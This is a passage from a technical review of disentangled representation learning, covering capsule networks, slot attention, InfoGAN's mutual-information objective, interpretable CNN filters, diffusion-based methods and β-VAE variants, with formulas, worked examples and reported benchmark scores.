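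Although changing one value may have a recognisable effect on the picture, changing one factor of the picture changes nearly all the values, so the code is far from compact in the sense used in the first section. Routing made the code less compact. Without routing, all six scores rose, the highest to 0.32, equivalent to an even spread over about 12 values.

Deliège and colleagues criticise the squashing function because one large value in a capsule limits how large the others can be. In their hit-or-miss layer, each value passes through its own sigmoid. Training pulls the capsule of the correct class towards a fixed point at which every value is 0.5 and pushes the other capsules away from theirs. Decoding the fixed point gives a prototype of the class, such as a typical 4, and changing one value alters, for example, the prototype's position, scale or stroke width. Their network had an error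 of 17% on affNIST, against 21% for the original CapsNet. The loss depends only on the distance to the fixed point, and rotation around that point does not change the distance, so the loss does not fix the axes either.

### Stacked capsule autoencoders

In *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders*, Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues (2019) trained capsules without class labels and reversed the direction of prediction, so that objects predict their parts instead of parts predicting objects.

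The first stage finds the parts. An encoder gives each part capsule a presence probability, six pose values (two for rotation, two for translation, one for scale and one for shear) and some extra features for properties such as colour. Each capsule also has a template, a small learned picture of its part. The decoder moves, turns and stretches the template as the pose values dictate and places the result in the image. Training maximises the likelihood

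p(y) = Π Σ πm · N(y; tm, σ²),

where the product runs over the pixels and the sum over the part capsules. Here y is the brightness of the pixel, tm is the brightness of the transformed template m at that pixel, and N is a Gaussian density. The weight πm is proportional to the part's presence probability times the template's opacity there. On MNIST, the 24 templates came to resemble pen strokes.

Unlike CapsNet's losses, this decoder gives each pose value a fixed geometric meaning. If the template is a disc, one value shifts it sideways and another enlarges it. The rotated code would draw the wrong discs, because there is no learned layer between the pose and the transformation to undo the mixing. The exception is a disc that sits off-centre in its template, by a distance c. Enlarging the template then also moves the disc, so the shift value must equal s1 minus c times the scale, which depends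 on both factors. The decoder fixes the axes only for the transformations its designers built in, not for the extra features.

The second stage groups parts into objects. A set transformer, an attention network that ignores the order of its inputs, takes all the parts as input and outputs the object capsules. Each object capsule k has a presence probability ak and a matrix OVk, which gives the object's pose relative to the viewer. For each part m, it also has a matrix OPkm, which gives the part's pose relative to the object. The predicted pose of the part is the product OVk · OPkm. For example, in one dimension, if an object is at position 10 with scale 2 and the part's offset is 3, the part's predicted position is 10 + 2 · 3 = 16. If the object moves to 12, the predicted position becomes 18, but the offset is still 3.

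The second likelihood measures how well the objects predict the poses xm found in the first stage:

p(x) = Π [ Σ wkm · N(xm; OVk · OPkm, λkm) ]^dm.

The product is over parts and the sum is over objects. The weight wkm is proportional to ak times the probability that object k contains part m, and λkm is the spread of the prediction. The exponent dm is the probability that part m is present, and it removes absent parts from the product. The encoder outputs the objects directly, so there is no routing loop.

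Kosiorek and colleagues first tested the second stage alone. They gave it sets of up to 11 points from two squares and a triangle, each moved, turned and resized independently. The best model assigned 2.8% of the points to the wrong shape. A version whose decoder predicted the points directly, without the geometric matrices, had an error of 26%.

When trained on images with the likelihoods alone, the model tended to use every capsule for every picture, or the same few capsules each time. Kosiorek and colleagues added a penalty that pushes each object capsule to be present in a fraction 1/C of the pictures, where C is the number of classes. Training therefore uses the number of classes but no labels for individual pictures. Without this penalty, accuracy on shifted MNIST digits fell from 98.7% to 88.2%.

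These accuracies come from sorting the pictures into ten clusters by their object presences and matching each cluster to a class. The same procedure gave 55.3% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 25.0% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, guessing gives 10% and a plain autoencoder had reached 31.4%. The MNIST and SVHN results equalled or came close to the best unsupervised results at the time. Kosiorek and colleagues attribute the poor CIFAR-10 result to the fixed templates and the lack of any model of the background. The accuracies do not show that any single capsule responds to only one digit, because there were 24 object capsules for ten digits and the clustering used all of them together.

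Capsule networks can use motion to learn parts when static images aren't enough. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) describes flow capsules, which learn parts without labels by estimating how the image moves. They outperformed stacked capsule autoencoders at unsupervised classification, especially on textured backgrounds.

### Testing the parse tree

Sabour and colleagues intended routing to build a parse tree for each picture by assigning every active capsule one parent capsule in the next layer. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such trees appear by training 121 versions of CapsNet with one to eight routing layers.

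If routing builds parse trees, a capsule's coupling coefficients should change from picture to picture. Mitterreiter and colleagues measured this variation against an ideal capsule that always couples to exactly one parent, and to each possible parent equally often. In networks with four routing layers, the variation was only 25% of the ideal in the second layer and 30% in the third, so the route through the middle of the network was largely the same across pictures.

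The capsules did not behave like detectors of parts either. A capsule's length should stay the same when a digit turns or moves, but lengths before and after a transformation became less correlated as the transformation grew. This also happened in the original CapsNet. In the deeper networks, every primary capsule was active for every picture, so none of them detected a part that only some digits have.

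Many capsules in the higher layers were dead, meaning their output stayed near zero for every picture. In the networks with four routing layers, 63% of the capsules in the fourth layer were dead. In the most accurate network with five routing layers, one layer had only three live capsules out of 32, too few for each of the ten digits to have its own.

Mitterreiter and colleagues attribute this to the gradients. The update to a capsule's outgoing matrix is proportional to the capsule's output, and the gradient that reaches the capsule is proportional to that matrix. When both are close to zero, neither can recover. The digit capsules avoid this because the margin loss acts on them directly.

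Capsule networks are also hard to scale up. The original design's routing layer would need about 44 billion parameters to handle photographs of the size used in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The deeper designs avoid this, but their best accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 79% with two routing layers to 43% with six. By 2023, the best capsule network had reached 60% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 91% for the leading models of other kinds.

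The evidence on whether routing improves accuracy is mixed. Mitterreiter and colleagues state that networks do better with fixed, equal coefficients than with routing. This was true of all 21 designs they list for affNIST, where the best design reached 92% with fixed coefficients and 88% with routing. But on CIFAR-10, routing was better in 19 of the 21 designs they list and tied in the other two. They tested only dynamic routing, so their results are weak evidence about stacked capsule autoencoders, which do not use it.

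### Comparison with ordinary convolutional networks

Gu and colleagues argue that CapsNet had outperformed a weak baseline in the 2017 affNIST test, a convolutional network that ended in fully connected layers. They replaced these layers with global average pooling, a standard step that averages each feature over all positions, and used CapsNet's larger filters. The new network classified 94.1% of affNIST digits correctly with 5.3 million parameters, compared with 79% for CapsNet with 13.5 million. Removing the routing from CapsNet raised its accuracy to 81.8%.

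These results show that capsules are unnecessary for robustness to small transformations, but affNIST does not measure disentanglement. Average pooling makes the network more invariant by discarding most of the information about position, which a capsule is supposed to keep.

CapsNet clearly beat the pooled network on overlapping digits, which are harder for average pooling because the average mixes features from both digits. Routing raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.3%. However, a convolutional network with large filters and fully connected layers reached 97.1%, while CapsNet's best result was 95.2%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no single convolutional network beat CapsNet in every test.

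In *SynDaCaTE*, Levi and van der Wilk (2025) looked for the step at which CapsNet fails, using generated pictures of characters made of lines, in which the pose of every part was known. With few training pictures, CapsNet was much less accurate than a convolutional network. When both received features from a network trained to find the parts, they improved greatly and performed about equally. CapsNet's main weakness is therefore in getting from the image to the parts, which its routing does not address. When the parts are already found, routing has no clear advantage over convolution.

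In the second step, inferring characters from lines, a set transformer with at least two layers had less than a tenth of the error of any other model. This fits a result from Kosiorek and colleagues, whose model's accuracy on MNIST fell from 95.3% to 27.1% when they replaced the set transformer in its object stage with an ordinary multilayer network.

### Replies and recent capsule research

Supporters of capsules have mostly responded by changing how they train the networks. Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2024), in *Masked Capsule Autoencoders*, accept that capsule networks have struggled with complex images. They first train the network without labels to fill in hidden parts of images, then train it to classify. On Imagenette, which has only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this improved accuracy by 9% over training with labels alone.

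*Capsule Network Projectors are Equivariant and Invariant Learners* (2024) uses capsules to help a self-supervised network keep information about viewpoint. The network predicted an object's rotation with an R² (the share of variance explained) 0.01 higher than earlier methods. The paper reports that larger capsule networks brought little improvement. Räuker and colleagues use capsules as their example of an interpretability method that may inspire later work but has limited direct value until it scales.

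Work on capsules continues on a modest scale. *MSPCaps* (2025) introduces a routing method that compares capsules from coarse and fine versions of the same image. *FastCaps* (2025) prunes CapsNet and simplifies its routing so that the network can run on reprogrammable chips. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) combines many capsule networks, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. It uses capsules because they work well on small data sets. *One-Shot Identification with Different Neural Network Approaches* (2026) uses a pair of identical capsule networks to compare two images.

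Some applications drop the idea of parts and wholes. *Enhancing Antimicrobial Molecule Prediction via Dynamic Routing Capsule Networks* (2025) applies the 2017 routing to descriptions of molecules. *Capsule Network-Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources* (2025) applies it to loan data and explains that the routing is based on agreement between learned features, without assuming that they form a part–whole structure.

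### From capsules to slots

Research on learning to represent objects without labels has largely moved to slots. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced a module that turns image features into a small set of vectors, called slots, each of which can represent one object. *Improving Object-centric Learning with Query Optimization* (2022) describes the steps. The module compares every slot with the features at every location by a dot product. At each location, a softmax over the slots divides the features among them, so the slots compete for each part of the image. The module then takes a weighted average of the features assigned to each slot, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot. After these steps have been repeated, a decoder reconstructs the image from the final slots.

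This is close to dynamic routing, where each lower capsule's coefficients also sum to 1 over the higher capsules. The main difference is that each digit capsule has its own matrices and stands for one class, whereas all slots share the same weights and any slot can hold any object. So two 4s in one picture can take two slots, but CapsNet has only one capsule for 4s and cannot represent both.

*Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) calls the final slots a disentangled summary of the scene, meaning that different objects occupy different slots. Position and size may still share units within a slot, because a decoder with a learned first layer can undo a rotation of the slot's values, as CapsNet's decoder can. Slots are also interchangeable, so the same unit may describe a cup in one picture and a dog in the next.

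Slots have scaled better than capsules. *QASA* (2026) describes slot attention as a mainstream approach and credits its progress on real photographs partly to DINOSAUR, a method that reconstructs the features of a pretrained vision network instead of pixels. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) reviews extensions to video, some of which learn by predicting motion or depth.

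Most slot models have only one level, so they do not represent how parts form objects. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, built two models with a second level. One finds objects and then divides each into parts, and the other finds parts and then groups them into objects. They compared the slots with object parts that people had outlined in photographs, and counted a part as found if its overlap with a slot was at least half of their combined area. The first model found 2.2% of the parts and the second 1.7%. When a model found both a part and its object, it almost always linked them correctly, but it found both for less than 1% of the parts.

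The second level was still slightly useful. A language model given slots from both levels of the first model answered 48.4% of questions about images correctly, compared with 47.5% with seven ordinary slots and 48.1% with 35. But it did best, at 49.3%, with the original features instead of slots.

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues suggest that the poor match with human outlines comes partly from the training objective. A chair can be treated as one object, as a back, a seat and four legs, or as many surfaces and edges. Reconstruction loss alone does not determine which division a model should learn.

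## InfoGAN: rewarding mutual information between code and output

The use of mutual information in training draws on two older ideas. *Graffe* (2025) states Linsker's infomax principle as choosing the representation f(x) that has the most mutual information with the input x. *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* (Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2019) describes Schmidhuber's predictability minimisation, from 1992, as making each unit hard to predict from the rest. Together, the two principles favour an informative code whose units don't repeat each other. If s1 and s2 are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the aligned and rotated codes satisfy both principles equally well.

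### Noise and code

An ordinary GAN's generator can use its random input in any way that produces realistic pictures, so a single number in that input need not control anything recognisable. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) divides this input into noise z and a short code c. In the disc example, c would have two units, intended for position and size, and z would supply any remaining variation. The researchers choose the distribution of c in advance, normally with independent units.

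Dividing the input is not enough, because the generator can ignore c and draw everything from z. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted a mutual information term from the generator's loss:

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) − λ · I(c; G(z, c)).

Here V is the ordinary GAN loss, G the generator, D the discriminator and λ a weight. If x is the generated picture, the mutual information is

I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c|x),

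where H(c) is the uncertainty about the code and H(c|x) is what remains of it once the picture is known.

### The lower bound

Calculating H(c|x) requires P(c|x), the true distribution of codes that could have produced a given picture, and there is no practical way to obtain it from a large generator. InfoGAN uses an auxiliary network Q to estimate it:

I(c; x) = H(c) + E[log P(c|x)]

= H(c) + E[log Q(c|x)] + E[KL(P(c|x) ‖ Q(c|x))]

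≥ H(c) + E[log Q(c|x)].

The last step drops the KL term, which is never negative. H(c) is constant because the distribution of c is fixed. To estimate the remaining term, the program draws c and z, generates a picture, and takes the logarithm of the probability that Q assigns to that c. Q needs no labels because the c used to generate each picture is known. Training adjusts both Q and the generator to raise the bound. Q shares most of its layers with the discriminator, so it adds little computation.

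Suppose c has two equally likely values, so H(c) is 1 bit, and Q's guess is right 90% of the time. If Q always gives its guess a probability of 0.9, the bound is

1 + 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits.

If Q is overconfident and assigns its guess a probability of 0.99, the bound falls to 0.32 bits, even though Q is right just as often. The true mutual information may also be higher than 0.53 bits. If 80% of the pictures reveal the code completely and the rest reveal nothing, the best possible guesser is still right 90% of the time, but the mutual information is 0.8 bits. Q would have to learn which pictures are uninformative to raise the bound from 0.53 to 0.8 bits.

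### What the codes came to control

For MNIST digits, Chen and colleagues used one code unit with ten equally likely values, two continuous units between −1 and 1, and 62 noise variables. In a test with the ten-valued unit, the bound quickly reached its maximum of log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, so Q could recover the value almost perfectly. When they trained Q alongside an ordinary GAN, whose generator was not rewarded for making the code recoverable, the bound indicated little mutual information.

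Changing the ten-valued unit usually changed the digit. The continuous units controlled slant and width, and the generator adjusted details of the stroke to keep the digits natural. Chen and colleagues matched each of the ten values to a digit class and used the unit as a classifier, which misclassified 5% of digits. This is impressive for a model trained without labels, but giving the unit ten equally likely values had already set the number of classes.

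The 5% error is the only measurement of disentanglement in the paper. For the other results, the researchers varied one unit at a time and looked at the pictures. On computer-generated faces, different continuous units controlled horizontal angle, vertical angle, lighting and the width of the face. On chairs, a continuous unit controlled rotation or width. The same value of the rotation unit sometimes produced different angles for different types of chair. On photographs of celebrities, ten categorical units captured variations including glasses, hairstyle and emotion.

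For each factor in the pictures of faces and chairs, Chen and colleagues chose the run out of five that most resembled earlier results from a supervised method. They also used different training settings for different factors. For chairs, the weight λ on the continuous unit was 10 for rotation and 0.05 for width. The pictures therefore do not show that one trained network separated all the factors.

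### Why mutual information cannot choose the axes

The main objection is that mutual information does not change when an invertible function recodes one of the variables. A generator that rotates (c1, c2) by 45 degrees before drawing the disc therefore has the same mutual information as one that uses c1 for position and c2 for size. Lin and colleagues add that even a completely mixed continuous code can have infinite mutual information with the picture, because an exact real number contains infinitely many bits.

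Something else must therefore favour particular axes, possibly the code's prior. Suppose position and size are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and so are the two code units. The rotated generator would then produce combinations that fill a diamond instead of a square. About 17% of its discs would have a position or size outside the range of the data, and large discs at the far right would be missing. The discriminator could detect this. With Gaussian factors and a Gaussian prior, however, the rotated and unrotated generators would produce the same distribution of pictures. Even the uniform prior does not exclude every mixture, because a swirl that turns the middle of the square and leaves its edges in place keeps the distribution uniform.

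The other candidate is the form of Q. For continuous units, Chen and colleagues used a factorised Gaussian, which has a mean and a standard deviation for each unit but cannot represent correlations between units. Suppose the noise z also shifts and resizes the disc slightly, so that the picture reveals position with a standard error of 0.1 and size with a standard error of 0.3. Under the aligned code, the errors in the two units are independent, and Q can describe them. Under the rotated code, each unit's error combines both, and the two errors have a correlation of −0.8. Q has to ignore this correlation, which lowers the bound by

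−½ · log₂(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.74 bits.

The true mutual information is the same for both codes, but training maximises a bound that is higher for the aligned code. The advantage disappears if position and size are equally uncertain, because the errors of the rotated units are then uncorrelated too.

The preference for the aligned code also disappears if Q has a fixed standard deviation. Maximising the bound then means minimising the total squared error of the recovered code, which is the same for the aligned code (0.01 + 0.09) and the rotated one (0.05 + 0.05). Lin and colleagues describe the original InfoGAN as having fixed unit variances, although the InfoGAN paper's appendix describes a network that outputs a standard deviation. *Where and What?* (2021) describes Q as learning to predict the code by regression, which is equivalent to the fixed version if the loss is squared error.

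Lin and colleagues trained a standard InfoGAN on the dSprites shapes for 288,000 steps, then replaced Q with one that could represent correlations. Disentanglement fell to the lowest possible score, and training soon stopped because the estimated covariance matrix had become degenerate. The factorised form clearly helps to keep training stable, but this failure makes it impossible to tell how much that form also helps to align the axes.

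### Later tests of InfoGAN

Several papers on VAEs had reported that InfoGAN disentangled poorly. Lin and colleagues traced much of the problem to unstable training. They added standard techniques for stabilising GANs to an existing implementation and roughly matched FactorVAE, a VAE that penalises total correlation. They then developed InfoGAN-CR, which adds a contrastive task. The generator draws two pictures that share the value of one code unit and differ in the others. An extra network learns to identify the shared unit, and the generator learns to make it easier to identify.

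The table gives scores on dSprites. For the FactorVAE score, the evaluator takes groups of pictures that share one true factor, finds the unit that varies least within each group, and measures how reliably that unit identifies the shared factor.

| Model | FactorVAE score | DCI disentanglement | Mutual information gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN, earlier reports | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| InfoGAN, stabilised | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
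| InfoGAN-CR | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| FactorVAE, penalty weight 40 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The contrastive task improved InfoGAN on all three measures, but FactorVAE still did better on two. Lin and colleagues used the true factors to choose settings for the models they trained, and these factors would be unavailable in a real application. They also proposed a method that needs no labels, which selects the trained model whose code agrees best with those of the other models. The InfoGAN-CR model selected this way had a FactorVAE score of 0.92 and a mutual information gap of 0.45.

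In theory, the contrastive task, like mutual information, does not favour separate factors over mixtures of them. If two discs share a value of the rotated unit u1, their positions and sizes may differ, but the sum of position and size is the same. A sufficiently powerful network can detect this shared sum as reliably as a shared position. The improvement probably comes from the kinds of change that real networks detect most easily. These need not match the factors a person has in mind. When Lin and colleagues made shapes vary in polar coordinates, the leading methods failed to recover angle and distance from the centre.

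InfoGAN-CR did much worse on other data sets. *DisDiff* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that it scored 0.02 for DCI disentanglement on drawings of cars, 0.48 on Shapes3D and 0.24 on MPI3D, a set of pictures of objects in a controlled setting. FactorVAE scored 0.16, 0.61 and 0.24 on the same data sets.

Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020) reported another failure of InfoGAN in *The Hessian Penalty*. They mixed 50,000 pictures of shoes with 50,000 edge drawings of shoes, which gave the data an obvious two-valued factor. A ProGAN (a GAN for larger pictures) trained with InfoGAN's loss did not find disentangled factors in this set. Training with their own penalty on interactions between units produced a unit that switched between drawings and finished shoes. They judged these results by looking at the pictures and gave no score for InfoGAN.

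### Mutual information for the filters of a classifier

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, used mutual information to make individual filters in an image classifier easier to interpret. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly it responds at each location. In an ordinary classifier, one filter may respond to both the head and the legs of a cat. Zhang and colleagues wanted each filter to respond to one part of one kind of animal. They trained the classifier with class labels but without labels for the parts.

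Their method compares each feature map with a set of fixed templates. For a map of n by n locations there are n² positive templates, one centred on each location. A positive template has the value τ at its centre and falls to −τ at a distance of half the map's width. A single negative template has the value −τ everywhere and stands for pictures of other classes. The fit between a map and a template is the sum of their products over all locations, and a higher fit makes the map more probable under that template. The loss for a filter is

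Loss = −I(X; T),

where X is the filter's feature map and T the template. The loss is low when the map makes clear whether the filter's class is present and, if so, at which single location the part appears.

A map with an activation of 2 at one location has a fit of 2τ with the template centred there. Splitting that activation equally between two locations half the map apart reduces the fit with the template at either location to τ − τ = 0. Training therefore discourages filters that respond in two distant places at once. The network also multiplies each map by the template centred on its strongest response, which removes activity elsewhere.

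The recoding objection does not apply here because the templates are fixed and the loss treats each filter separately. If a head filter and a leg filter were each replaced by a mixture of the two, each filter's map would have two peaks and fit the templates badly. But the templates specify only where a filter responds, so a filter that responded to the head in some pictures and a leg in others could still have a low loss.

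The filters became more consistent. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a filter's active region overlapped the best-matching labelled animal part. For classifiers that recognised one kind of animal, the average rose from 0.35 to 0.65 in AlexNet and from 0.50 to 0.77 in VGG-16, both standard networks. They measured the maps after multiplying them by a template, which removes distant activity and may account for some of the gain. The location of the strongest response relative to landmarks such as the head also varied less. Many filters represented heads, and the loss does not prevent several filters from learning the same part.

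On one set of animal images, VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 95.4% when it had to recognise a single kind of animal, but rose from 89.7% to 91.6% when it had to distinguish six. *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) later extended the aim from parts with a definite shape to regions without one, such as the sky, by dividing the filters into groups.

### Diffusion models

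Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for generating pictures. They learn to remove noise from a picture in small steps and generate new pictures by starting from pure noise. Their intermediate states are as large as the picture, so they have no short code to disentangle.

*InfoDiffusion* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) added an encoder that gives the denoising network a short code. A powerful denoiser can ignore this code, just as a GAN's generator can, so the training objective includes a mutual information term. At the recommended weight, this term exactly cancels the VAE's penalty on the information in each picture's code, leaving a requirement that the codes of all pictures together follow the prior. InfoDiffusion scored 0.34 for DCI disentanglement on Shapes3D, compared with 0.28 for a β-VAE, but it scored only 0.11 at another setting of the prior's weight.

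InfoDiffusion was also tested on photographs of celebrities, using a score called TAD. For each attribute that at least one unit detects well, TAD takes the difference in accuracy between the best and second-best unit, then adds up these differences. InfoDiffusion scored 0.30 and captured three attributes, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 0.16 and captured two.

Yang and colleagues' DisDiff instead reduces mutual information between the parts of the code. It starts with a trained diffusion model and learns a separate vector for each presumed factor. During training, it generates a picture using only one of these vectors and encodes the result again. The loss is low if the encoder recovers that vector's effect on the picture and the other vectors stay as they would have been without that vector. On Shapes3D, DCI disentanglement was 0.72 with this loss and 0.41 without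 it. On the celebrity photographs, DisDiff's TAD of 0.31 was barely higher than InfoDiffusion's.

Newer methods score much higher using other techniques. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports TAD scores of 0.64 for EncDiff and 0.91 for both DyGA and its own method. EncDiff uses cross-attention, which lets each location in the picture draw on particular parts of the code. DyGA, introduced in *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (Jun, Park and colleagues, 2024), pulls the values of each unit towards separate clusters. Chi and colleagues combine cross-attention with a loss that penalises overlap between the changes that different parts of the code produce. On MPI3D, the architecture mattered more than the added loss. Replacing cross-attention lowered their DCI disentanglement from 0.71 to 0.44, while removing the loss lowered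 it to 0.64.

Mutual information still helps explain why diffusion training produces informative codes. *Graffe* proves that reducing the usual denoising loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the data and the learned features, given the noisy data. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) interprets its training objective as maximising mutual information between slots and the picture. *CoFi-UCGen* (2026) uses a binary code and relates the mutual information between code and picture to how well an encoder recovers the code. In its experiment on car photographs, pictures generated from the same bits became more similar in content as mutual information rose. All three results concern how much information the code carries, and rotating the code would not change that amount.

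Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex*, used mutual information to interpret a code they had already learned. They trained a VAE on recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques and divided its latent units into groups. They then altered one group at a time and guided a diffusion model to generate an image that had high mutual information with the altered values. Altering different groups changed an object's pose, its category or details within the category. They learned the groups using labels for rotation and category, because earlier work had suggested that disentanglement needs some supervision.

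## The β-VAE and its successors: penalising dependence between latent units

InfoGAN draws its code from a fixed distribution with independent units, so training only has to make the generator use them. In a VAE, the decoder already needs an informative code to reconstruct the image, but the encoder can produce units that depend on one another. The β-VAE and its successors change the VAE's training objective to reduce this dependence.

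### A heavier weight on the KL term

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, made one change to the VAE objective from the first section. They multiplied the KL term by a number β, usually greater than 1:

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Higgins et al. derived the β-VAE objective from a constrained problem, in which the model reconstructs the data as well as possible while keeping the KL term below a limit. β is the multiplier on that constraint, so a larger β penalises the KL term more heavily. The best value depends on the data and the network and can't be learned during training, so they chose it using a score computed from labelled data or by inspecting the images the model generated.

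If the encoder gives a unit the mean μ and variance σ², and the prior is a standard Gaussian, the unit's KL term is

½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

This penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. If that holds for every picture, the unit carries no information. For the unit to carry information, the encoder must give different pictures different means or reduce the variance, and both raise the penalty.

The disc example shows why a high β blurs the reconstructions. Let s1 and s2 be independent Gaussians with variance one, each with its own unit. Suppose an error e in position lowers the reconstruction term by 50e², and the same error in size lowers it by only 5e². The objective is then highest when the error variance is β/100 for position and β/10 for size. A unit shuts off if its error variance reaches 1. The table gives the information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

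| β | Error variance, position | Information, position | Error variance, size | Information, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |

When the latent code gives the position only roughly, the decoder's best output is an average of discs at all the plausible positions, which has a soft edge. At β = 20 the average must also cover every size.

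### Splitting the KL term

The KL term charges for three different things. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes across the whole data set, and q(zj) the distribution of unit j alone. Because the prior is a product of separate distributions p(zj),

log [q(z|x) / p(z)] = log [q(z|x) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / Π q(zj)] + Σ log [q(zj) / p(zj)].

The added quantities cancel, so the two sides are equal. Averaging over pictures and their codes gives the split that Chen and colleagues published in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*:

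average KL = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σ KL(q(zj) ‖ p(zj)).

I(x; z) is the mutual information between picture and code, and TC(z) is the total correlation of the units. The last sum, the dimension-wise term, measures how far each unit's overall distribution is from its prior.

In the table above, the units are independent and each follows the prior exactly, so the KL term is entirely mutual information. Raising β from 1 to 4 removes 0.69 nats of this information from each unit without making the code any more disentangled.

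In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) used a similar split to argue that penalising mutual information more heavily may be neither necessary nor desirable. They noted that InfoGAN disentangles even though its objective encourages information in the code, whereas the β-VAE limits it. The two quantities differ slightly, because InfoGAN's is the mutual information between a sampled code and the image generated from it, while the VAE's is between a real image and its encoding.

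Like InfoGAN's reward, the β-VAE's limit on this information cannot determine the axes by itself. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty on mutual information, their results did not change significantly.

### Estimating total correlation

Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE and Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE both subtract a total correlation penalty, γ · TC(z), from the ordinary VAE objective. Their objectives are equivalent. The β in β-TCVAE is the total weight on total correlation, so it equals 1 + γ.

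Total correlation is hard to calculate because finding q(z) for a single code requires averaging q(z|x) over the whole data set. For dSprites, that means averaging over 737,280 images, and the average has to be recalculated after every training step because the encoder has changed.

FactorVAE avoids the calculation by training a discriminator. It takes a batch of codes and shuffles the values of each unit separately across the batch. The codes (1, 1) and (−1, −1), for example, might become (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Shuffling keeps each unit's own distribution but destroys the dependence between units. The discriminator learns to output the probability D(z) that a code is unshuffled, and the estimate is

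TC(z) ≈ E[log (D(z) / (1 − D(z)))],

averaged over unshuffled codes. If the units are independent, the best discriminator always outputs 0.5 and the estimate is zero.

The β-TCVAE needs no second network. For a batch of M pictures from a data set of N, it estimates the density of code zi as

log q(zi) ≈ log [ (1 / (N · M)) · Σ q(zi|xj) ],

where the sum runs over the pictures xj in the batch. The batch includes the picture that produced zi. This matters because q(zi|x) is close to zero for most other pictures, so a random batch without it would make the code look almost impossible. The same formula, applied to one unit at a time, gives the individual distributions. The estimate is too low on average, but it adds no settings to tune.

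Kim and Mnih found that the discriminator is biased too, consistently underestimating the total correlation. The true value still fell during training, and fell further when γ was larger. This may partly explain why FactorVAE did best on dSprites with γ = 40, while a total weight of 6 worked well for the β-TCVAE.

A low total correlation does not prove that a code is disentangled, since a code that ignores the picture has a total correlation of zero. Noise can also hide dependence, because the penalty applies to sampled codes, while researchers usually take the encoder's means as the representation. Suppose the means of two units have variance 0.1 and correlation 0.8, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.9 to each. The sampled units then have a correlation of only 0.08. Locatello and colleagues found that trained models had uncorrelated sampled units but correlated means.

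### Matching covariances

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan proposed a simpler penalty in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*. Their DIP-VAE computes a covariance matrix C from each batch and pushes it towards the identity matrix by subtracting

λ₁ · Σ Cij² + λ₂ · Σ (Cii − 1)²

from the VAE objective. The first sum runs over pairs of different units and the second over single units.

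The covariance of the sampled codes is the covariance of the encoder's means plus the average variance of its noise. The noise is independent across units, so any covariance between two units comes from their means. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the means alone, so noise cannot mask correlation between them. DIP-VAE-I also keeps every unit active, which can split one factor across several units when there are more units than factors. DIP-VAE-II applies the penalty to the sampled codes, so a spare unit can contain only noise without being penalised.

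### Raising the capacity gradually

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, kept the KL term whole but gave it a target that rises during training:

E[log p(x|z)] − γ · |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|.

The dSprites experiments used γ = 1,000 and raised C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. The low C early in training forces the model to encode only what improves the reconstruction most, and raising C lets it encode more detail.

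To see which factors come first, they trained a generator that received the true factors of dSprites through a noisy channel of limited capacity. Below 5 nats, it used only horizontal and vertical position, equally. Scale entered at about 6 nats. The generated images showed the correct shape at 15.4 nats and the correct rotation at 23.8. Similarly, as β falls from a high value in the disc example, the position unit reaches 1.15 nats before the size unit switches on at β = 10.

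A VAE trained with the rising capacity target on coloured dSprites shapes developed separate units for position, size, shape, rotation and colour, and produced sharp reconstructions. Burgess and colleagues judged this from pictures and reported no disentanglement scores. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) argues that a hand-set schedule is hard to control and may harm disentanglement on other data sets. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) combines the capacity target and the total correlation penalty in a single loss, with the β-VAE and FactorVAE as special cases.

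### The experiments of 2017 and 2018

These early results are now mainly of historical interest, because diffusion methods such as DisDiff outperform FactorVAE on some of the same data sets.

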